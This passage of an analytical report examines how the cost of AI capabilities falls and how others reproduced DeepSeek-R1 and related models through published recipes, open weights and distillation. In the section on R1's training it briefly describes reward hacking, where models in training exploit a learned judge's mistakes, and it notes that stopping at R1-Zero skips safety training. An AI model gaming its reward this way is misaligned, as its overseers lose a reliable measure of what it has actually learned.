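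Lambert has used both arguments. In April, in Interconnects, he called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities a "total blessing". He also accepted that releasing text models above a certain level might be morally grey because of the potential for cyber abuse. If the delay was a blessing, a release without it would have had a real downside. His October revision, in which "fine" includes a painful period of repair, is closer to his April view than the original claim was.

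The two arguments also have different implications for the benefits. If a strong model needs a hundred chips, many small criminals can't run it, and a small hospital's security team can't either. If open models stay far behind, they put little pressure on frontier companies and give defenders second-rate tools. Saxe argues for loosening the rules on closed models because the gap between open and closed models is short, so attackers will soon have something comparable anyway.

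One can combine the arguments by treating the delay as time to prepare. AISI takes roughly this view of cyber defence, arguing that people with access to the strongest closed systems should act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This requires a delay long enough for repairs, and people have to make them. That can work for software, where one company can fix a flaw for millions of users, but a few months' warning helps much less against a biological weapon.

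## How fast the cost of a given capability falls, and who gains

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that training gets cheaper, but they disagree about who benefits. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* more than a year before DeepSeek's releases. It is still the clearest explanation of why small developers can gain a lot without catching up.

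### What a dollar of training buys

A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The chips available at the time determine how many operations that money buys, a relationship the model calls f_h. The training methods available at the time, f_a, determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs. So performance *p* is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. A model's practical abilities, such as solving programming problems, depend on performance but can appear abruptly as performance rises.

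A given capability becomes cheaper to train over time because chips provide more computing power per dollar and training methods need less of it. The computing power a dollar of AI chips provided doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in recognising images. Together, these changes cut the cost of training a program to label pictures with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

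Suppose that reaching some level of performance costs $100 million this year, and that spending more always buys a better model. If training becomes cheaper by next year, there are two effects. A developer who only wants the old level can reach it for less than $100 million, which is the access effect. A developer who spends the full $100 million again gets a better model, which is the performance effect.

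### A hundredfold gap

A developer with $1 million who wants a capability that costs $100 million today has to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold. If the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln 100 / ln *g* years, or about 5 years at 2.5-fold a year and 2.6 years at 6-fold. A hobbyist with $10,000 needs a second hundredfold fall and so waits twice as long.

By the time the small developer reaches that capability, a leader who still spends $100 million gets what would cost $10 billion with today's chips and methods. This is true at either rate, because faster progress shortens the small developer's wait but the leader still has a hundred times as much money. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as Lambert suggested, that hundredfold advantage always gives the leader the same lead in performance, and the small developer stays behind by the length of that wait.

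In practice the leaders' budgets have grown too. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks estimates of the most expensive training run to date and finds that the cost had risen roughly tenfold by July 2026, or about doubled every year. A leader who started at $100 million and doubled its budget every year through a five-year wait would then spend $3.2 billion on a run, 3,200 times the small developer's budget.

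Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now barely improves the leaders' results, while the cost of matching them continues to fall. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The task can also set a ceiling. For example, a voice assistant that understands only a fixed set of commands gains nothing from learning rare words. Some misuse probably has such a ceiling, and a low one, because a fraudster whose model already writes convincing scam emails in any language has little reason to want a better model.

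Ceilings also weaken any defence that relies on having better AI than attackers, because near a ceiling the leaders have no better model. They can still run many more copies, but the outcome depends more on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Specialised tools are another exception to the rule that leaders reach a capability first, since some need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

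The basic model rests on two assumptions: every developer has the same methods, and each can use only AI models it has trained itself. Published recipes make the first assumption more realistic. When developers keep methods secret, the leaders have a better f_a than everyone else, and other developers have to rediscover the methods or hire people who know them. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. The second assumption fails when weights are open, because developers can then use models that others have trained.

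The leaders may also have a better f_h. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that compute bought on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A newcomer that rents chips for a few weeks therefore probably gets fewer operations per dollar than a leader with long contracts.

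### Training GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a public project for training small language models cheaply. In January 2026 he reported that it could match the full GPT-2 for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). His run took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

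The cost had fallen further by 5 February, when nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* showed a time of 2.76 hours, or about $66 at the same hourly price. One of the improvements was lower-precision arithmetic, the kind of saving DeepSeek had described in its V3 report.

Part of the 600-fold fall in cost came from cheaper computing. If chips gave twice as much computing per dollar every two years, they account for a factor of about 11. That leaves a factor of a little over 50 for better methods, data and use of the chips, or about 1.8-fold a year.

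This is unusually good evidence because anyone can check the code and repeat the run. In 2019, two Brown graduates needed about $50,000 of cloud computing to copy GPT-2; a student could now do it for the price of a textbook. But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and many people have spent years optimising this task. Nobody has a comparable record for a model on the scale of GPT-4, so researchers have to estimate that trend indirectly.

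### Why the estimates differ so much

The usual approach is to collect data on many models and work out how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given score. Tests soon become too easy to be informative, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which each model has an ability and each test a difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The paper's main estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year, but the plausible range is 2-fold to 50-fold.

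MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures something more closely related to replication. For each level of ability, it tracks the model that has reached that level with the least compute so far, whether or not it was at the frontier. By one way of averaging the results, the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, while the median is 16-fold. At the 60-fold rate, a follower would need 13 months to close a hundredfold gap in compute.

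Figures like these depend on very few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the main estimates, some of which its author helped to produce, and notes that fitting a trend to a handful of models has sometimes implied improvements of 30,000-fold a year. An influential 2024 study estimated 3-fold a year by wrongly assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. A critic calculated that this error could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. The review's author gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

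| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, quoting Karpathy | Money to match GPT-2, including cheaper chips | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given ability | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | Compute for a given ability, including post-training | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | Least compute that has reached a given ability | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

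Cheaper chips would shorten the last three waits a little. Estimates of efficiency progress have not converged much. In October 2026, Tadepalli found that they still differed by a factor of ten (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

A small developer who follows a published training recipe may not get all of the measured progress. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a 10-fold improvement every year would amount to a million-fold gain, and Epoch AI doubts that changes in the networks could account for that much. It attributes a large share to better training data, including text written by other models. Developers rarely release their data, so if this is right, even a detailed paper on architecture and algorithms leaves out much of what made its model efficient. Training on another model's outputs also inflates the measured progress, because researchers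 normally count the compute used to train the new model but not the compute used to train the older one.

People who only want to run a model have also gained quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. The same researchers estimate that better algorithms contribute about 3-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

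### Better methods help big spenders more

Some of the same MIT researchers have questioned whether efficiency improves at one rate for everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, including the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM to the Transformer that language models now use. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. The influential 2024 study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

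Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained both Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they demanded lower error, which takes more compute. Their curves imply a 352-fold saving in compute from switching to the Transformer alone, when extended to a typical large training run of 2023. Balancing model size better against the amount of training text cut compute by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. With the smaller improvements, the total saving came to about 3,360-fold. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips.

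Researchers call a training method scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ operations and reduces it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If most progress is like this, the biggest spenders will gain far more than others from the same published paper. This happened with the Transformer and with the rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, both published openly. The price of training last year's frontier model may still fall quickly, because the training run is large enough to benefit from these methods, but the models that a student can train improve much more slowly.

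The result from Gundlach and colleagues is bad news for hobbyists but much less so for a start-up, which would get most of the benefit of both major advances. One modern chip at full speed performs 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds. With $1 million, a company could rent enough chips for roughly 4 × 10²³ operations, about thirty times as many as in the 2023 run to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves.

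The experiments were also much smaller than the scale that matters most. The largest network had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions depend on extending the curves across about five powers of ten. The study didn't test better data or cover the training that produces reasoning models. Its results are still a reason for caution about the waits in the table, because past gains measured against an obsolete design don't guarantee further gains over current ones.

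Small developers also have trouble finding such methods themselves. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed earlier advances and ran some small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The team found that the most important advances had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one, so a company with little compute might discard it. Publication is most valuable to followers in such cases, because someone else has already run the large experiment.

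### What DeepSeek's figures count

DeepSeek's two well-known cost figures are estimates of the cost of renting chips for the final training runs. For V3, the company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million. The run took about eight weeks.

The figure for R1 came later. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and then for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000, or $294,000 at the same price. This covers only the reinforcement learning and other post-training that turned V3's base model into R1, so a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for both stages, about $5.9 million.

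The cost figures for R1 and V3 leave out salaries, chip purchases, earlier experiments and the collection of the original training text. In an older study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs, and hardware for 47 to 67 percent.

Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gives some idea of how much the experiments cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models each company released. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, about 23 percent of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12 percent of it on final runs. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, with about 10 percent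 going to final runs. The rest went on experiments, generating data, basic research and unreleased models.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, V3's $5.576 million would imply roughly $25 million to $58 million of research compute. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the company knows its actual ratio, but it suggests that people who took $5.6 million as the cost of building a lab like DeepSeek greatly underestimated it.

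For someone who only wants to copy V3, though, the headline figure is less misleading, because they can rent chips and use the paper to skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu tested whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, as would be expected if they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax appeared to spend a larger share, but Z.ai did not, and MiniMax's difference largely disappeared when its video models were left out. The test is inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide margins of error.

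R1 is better evidence for the access effect. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on mathematics and science tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On that estimate, DeepSeek spent $294,000 on an improvement that might have cost $50 million if it had instead made V3's pretraining run ten times larger. Reasoning models are more expensive to use, and the gain may be smaller outside mathematics and science. But, as Mowshowitz noted, anyone with a good base model could now add reasoning training too.

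### What the leaders spend now

The leading developers now have much larger budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the company spends the cost of V3's final run about every 75 minutes. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion in the filing that Nolan describes.

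These sums also pay for research and serving customers, so they aren't training budgets. Developers seldom disclose what a single run costs. The estimates that Poleg tracks had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, still below the billion dollars that Epoch AI had forecast for the largest runs by 2027.

Counting operations avoids some of the accounting problems. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 940 septillion operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is the highest figure in Epoch AI's database, although about half of the notable models there have no figure. A common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token gives about 3.3 septillion for V3's pretraining. By these estimates, Astra took roughly 280 times as much compute as V3. Running that many operations on V3's chips, at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed,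 would cost around $1.6 billion. OpenAI probably paid less per operation, because newer chips are more efficient.

Many companies have $10 million, which would be enough to repeat V3's final run. Very few could afford to repeat Astra's, even if OpenAI published every detail of how it was trained. Costs would have to fall about 280-fold for a run like Astra's to become as cheap as V3's was. That would take a little over three years if costs fell 6-fold a year, and about six years if they fell 2.5-fold a year.

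## What the DeepSeek-R1 recipe let others reproduce

R1 is an unusually good test of how much a published recipe helps others, because so many people tried to copy it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) compares more than twenty projects. Some repeated the training method in DeepSeek's paper. Others trained their models on R1's answers, for which they hardly needed the paper.

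### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with V3's base model, which it had pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, and gave it problems whose answers software could check. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran its code against a set of tests. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not give the model worked solutions or grade its intermediate steps. It also chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in training learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

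The rule for turning rewards into changes to the weights is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of 16 answers to each question. If answer *i* earns reward *r_i*, its "advantage" is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If 12 of the 16 are right, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so each right answer has less effect when right answers are common. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the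 model learns nothing from the question.

A model therefore improves only on problems that it can already solve occasionally, which is why the base model matters so much. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. As their answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves, and they made no meaningful progress on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition that developers use as a standard test. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights or more.

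DeepSeek had already published GRPO in 2024 as an alternative to PPO that needs less computing power. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second model about as large as the one being trained to estimate how good each answer is. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead. The choice of GRPO wasn't decisive. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics test, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

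DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The answers also grew much longer, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

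1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero had produced the solutions, and people and V3 had rewritten the correct ones.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
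4. It ran a last, shorter round of reinforcement learning on both checkable problems and general requests. Two further models scored the answers to general requests for helpfulness and safety.

After these stages, the model scored 59.0, 74.0, 78.1 and finally 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. The finished model was barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. Someone who wanted only the problem-solving ability could stop at R1-Zero, and would also skip the stage in which DeepSeek trained the model to avoid harmful answers.

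### What DeepSeek withheld

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, but not the practice problems, the 800,000 examples or the training code. It also left out many of the settings, as Zhang and colleagues complained in May 2025. The expanded paper published in *Nature* that September supplied many of these. It also described the practice problems (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), but DeepSeek still did not release them.

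Good practice problems take work to assemble. Programming contest sites don't publish the tests they use to judge entries, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write tests for more than 7,600 problems, then checked those tests against solutions known to be right or wrong. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because software couldn't reliably grade them.

Other teams quickly published collections of checkable problems. Zhang and colleagues list sixteen, with between 1,000 and 773,000 problems each. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rewrote competition questions so that every answer was a whole number, which software could check with little room for error. Several teams discarded problems that a model always solved or never solved. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of easier and harder problems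 and found that a small model learned best from problems it solved some of the time, as expected from the GRPO formula.

Teams that set out to repeat the method from the R1 paper sometimes also used the finished model's weights. KodCode, a large collection of programming problems, used R1 to write the solutions and tests.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

The cheapest replication was TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers applied reinforcement learning to a model with 3 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family and spent less than $30 on compute, according to Ji and colleagues. The model learned to check and correct its own attempts at arithmetic and logic puzzles. This confirmed the basic effect, but solving such puzzles falls well short of R1's capabilities.

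Experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, are more informative because DeepSeek had tried its own method on the same model and reached 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. A team at the Chinese company StepFun reached 48.1 percent with PPO, rewarding only correct answers. ByteDance found several flaws in GRPO, including a tendency for the model's answers to become nearly identical, and reached 50.0 percent with a corrected version and only 17,000 training problems. Another method, VAPO, reached 60.4 percent. Within a few months, outsiders had improved on DeepSeek's result at this size. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the replications were fairly clear evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance.

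However, no project in the survey came near R1-Zero's 77.9 percent with reinforcement learning alone. (The survey gives R1-Zero's score as 71.0, an earlier figure.) The obvious difference is the base model. Anyone could download V3's base, but none of the surveyed projects reran the training on it. That would have taken hundreds of advanced chips to generate millions of long answers from a model with 671 billion weights. The replications therefore confirm that the method works and that smaller teams could use it on smaller models, but not that those teams could have built R1.

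Most replications also began with Qwen models, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed what it trained them on, so the gains are hard to interpret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which rewarding a model for the wrong things raised its score as much as rewarding correct answers, and suggests that this can happen when the training text already contains the test questions. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore be better recall.

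DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 or any other reasoning model existed whose output could have entered its training text. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version scored 7.9. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions did not exist when Alibaba released the model, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6. The method therefore taught the model something it couldn't have remembered, although 18.1 percent is far below R1's performance.

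### Learning from R1's answers

Many of the best-known copies of R1 involved no reinforcement learning. Their makers had R1 solve problems, kept the correct solutions with their full reasoning, and fine-tuned an existing model to imitate them. DeepSeek had done the same with its 800,000 examples. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent after this kind of fine-tuning, which was also far cheaper.

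The table shows the main projects of both kinds, with figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Project | Starting model | Training material | AIME 2024, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Number and logic puzzles | Not reported |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek's own run | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics, code and science | 47.0 |
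| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun) | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | 48.1 |
| DAPO (ByteDance) | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50.0 |
| *Fine-tuning on worked reasoning* | | | |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94,000 of its 220,000 problems | 36.7 |
| s1 (version 1.1) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples | 56.7 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 examples | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek's own run | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples | 72.6 |
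| AM | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 million examples | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76,000 examples, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0 |
| AM | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.4 million examples | 76.5 |

Fine-tuning of this kind can cost very little. Training the first version of s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Sky-T1, a model from another Berkeley group, cost less than $450 to train on 17,000 examples. These figures exclude what Alibaba had already paid to build the starting model.

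The results from s1 and LIMO are surprising because so few examples improved the models so much. The final counts understate the work of choosing those examples, which both teams selected carefully, s1 from 59,000 questions and LIMO from tens of millions. Still, a thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. The starting model probably already had most of the knowledge, and the examples taught it to work through problems at length and check its answers.

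Small differences between these scores mean little, because each year's AIME has only 30 questions and one more correct answer adds over three percentage points. Of the projects that published examples for fine-tuning, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported properly removing test questions from their data. Both still did worse on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, with Light-R1 scoring 64.3 percent and LIMO 44.5 percent. OpenThoughts, fine-tuned on 114,000 examples, fell from 68.0 percent on the 2024 competition to 49.3 percent on the 2025 one.

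The missing data seems to have mattered more for small models. Light-R1 and AM matched DeepSeek's fine-tuned model with 32 billion weights, but Open-R1 fell well short of DeepSeek's model with 7 billion weights, which scored 55.5. Hugging Face had planned to rebuild the whole R1 process in Open-R1, but Open-R1's result comes from the first part, which covered only mathematics. DeepSeek's examples also covered programming, science and general tasks, though nobody has established that this caused the difference.

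These projects provide little evidence about the value of a recipe. Fine-tuning a model on good examples was already a standard technique, and the developers needed almost nothing from DeepSeek except examples of R1's reasoning. If DeepSeek had released the weights without a paper, AM and Light-R1 could have gone ahead much as they did. With the paper but no access to the model, they would have had to use reinforcement learning, which was slower and less effective, or find another teacher model. Sky-T1's developers used Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher and published their model ten days before DeepSeek released R1. The first version of s1 was trained on the output of Google's Gemini, a closed model.

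The paper and the weights were most useful together. The Chinese company Skywork took the 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning and added reinforcement learning on about 105,000 problems. Its score rose from 72.6 to 79.7 percent, matching R1 on this one test with about a twentieth as many weights. The same method raised the score of DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion weights, from 28.9 to 43.1 percent.

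### How rivals worked out o1's method

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all built reasoning models without a recipe from OpenAI. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model online ten weeks later, on 20 November, and released R1 on 20 January 2025. Alibaba also released QwQ-32B-Preview in November, which scored 50.0 percent on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's comparison. Moonshot AI published an account of its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1, and it used a different reinforcement learning formula from DeepSeek's.

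They had some help. OpenAI had announced that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so competitors knew which approach to try and that it worked. DeepSeek already had GRPO and a strong base model. It may even have been working on the idea before o1 appeared. Its paper describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, but the phrase "prior to the launch" of o1 could date either the experiment or the release of the Qwen model. OpenAI staff reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained on their models' outputs, which would make the rediscovery less independent. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI.

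Secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of ten weeks over the first rival preview and about four months over a rival model of equal strength. Its competitors had good researchers and base models of their own, and hardly needed the R1 paper to get started. The paper instead helped university groups, start-ups and companies that hadn't yet worked out the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

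Even for developers who used it, the DeepSeek-R1 paper probably made the method available only weeks or months sooner, since Moonshot described a similar approach at the same time. But o1 is only one case, and its method was simple enough to test on a small model, unlike advances whose benefits appear only in very large experiments.

### Models with nothing held back

The R1 paper left out the data, so it can't show how useful a complete recipe would be. Olmo 3 comes closer to a complete recipe. Its non-profit developer, Ai2, released it in November 2025 with the training text, code, logs and copies of the model from every stage of training, so other teams can change a step partway through.

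Ettinger and colleagues also reported the training time in unusual detail. Training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, with about 47 days for pretraining and its related stages and about nine for post-training. This would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The total includes crashes, repeated runs and testing, but not the research behind the recipe, which Ai2 had developed mostly on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

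The nine days of post-training show a limit to what other teams can reuse from documentation. Ai2 ran each stage several times with different settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, no theory is good enough to predict the best settings for a given base model. A team that applied Ai2's recipe to another base model would have to search for settings again. The learning rate and other settings in the R1 paper are also specific to V3, though they are a good place to start.

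In December 2025, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. It scored 80.6 percent on the 2024 AIME and 78.1 percent on the 2025 AIME. On the 2024 test, a non-profit with a fully public recipe had matched R1 within eleven months, using a much smaller model. Ai2 had fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of long reasoning before the reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the result.

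Olmo 3.1 came close to the best models of its size whose makers released only the weights. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on about six times as much text as Olmo, scored 80.8 on the 2024 AIME and 70.9 on the 2025 one. Olmo was weaker than Qwen at programming (83.3 percent against 90.2 on one test) and on graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3). The full R1 had scored 71.5 on a set of such questions. A model's knowledge of science depends heavily on its size and the amount of text in pretraining, and much less on post-training.

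The gap was wider against the strongest open-weight models of any size. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion weights had scored 85.7 and 81.5 on the two competitions by May 2025, seven months before Olmo 3.1. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the best open-weight reasoning models were mostly Chinese when Olmo 3 came out, among them Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Olmo 3 was competitive only among models of its own size, though Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of its developers, argues that fully open models need to compete on performance and not just replicate what others released 6 to 12 months earlier.

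Full documentation does not guarantee a strong model, either. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, has 70 billion weights, more than twice as many as Olmo 3, but scored 0.3 percent on the 2024 AIME in Ai2's tests. K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion weights, scored 78.4 percent. The developers of all three models published their data and methods, so the difference in scores comes from what they chose to do and how well they did it.

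In 2026 Ai2 moved part of its effort to much smaller models. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a way to study language models with modest compute. They are far too small to compete with open-weight leaders such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ai2 also acknowledges that not everyone can use a complete recipe. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) notes that universities and smaller laboratories often rely on other people's models, data and code "because they cannot reproduce them from scratch".

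Olmicro suggests that the R1 method now works on smaller models than it once did. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest of the five models raised its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 37.4 to 77.3 percent, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). DeepSeek had made no progress with a model more than twice as large, although it was measuring progress on the harder AIME. One likely reason for the difference is that developers now prepare base models for this kind of training. Ai2, for instance, included examples of step-by-step reasoning in the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining. A team that applies the same R1 recipe to a newer base model can therefore expect better results than teams got in early 2025.

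## How much copying relies on a stronger model's outputs

Many of the best-known copies of R1 were trained on R1's answers, which DeepSeek's licence allowed. A developer can also train on a closed model's answers, though the companies that sell access forbid it. If followers catch up mainly this way, keeping training methods secret protects the leaders much less than it seems to, because others can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. American officials have adopted a strong version of this explanation for how followers catch up, but several people who build or follow open models think it is exaggerated.

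### How distillation works today

In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model don't get the full set of probabilities. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student to predict them.

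The teacher model can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, grade the student model's attempts or clean up the developer's existing text. Lambert describes this as a shortcut to more compute, because a laboratory that can't get enough chips can pay for answers produced on someone else's. Chinese laboratories have a particular reason to do this, but he notes that developers everywhere, including his own team at Ai2, use synthetic data.

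A stronger model's full reasoning is usually its most useful output for training a student model, because the student can be trained to imitate every step rather than just the final answer. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding Gemini's too.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much the reasoning adds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the output of three commercial models and tested it on school math word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

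| Training material | GSM8K, percent | MATH, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

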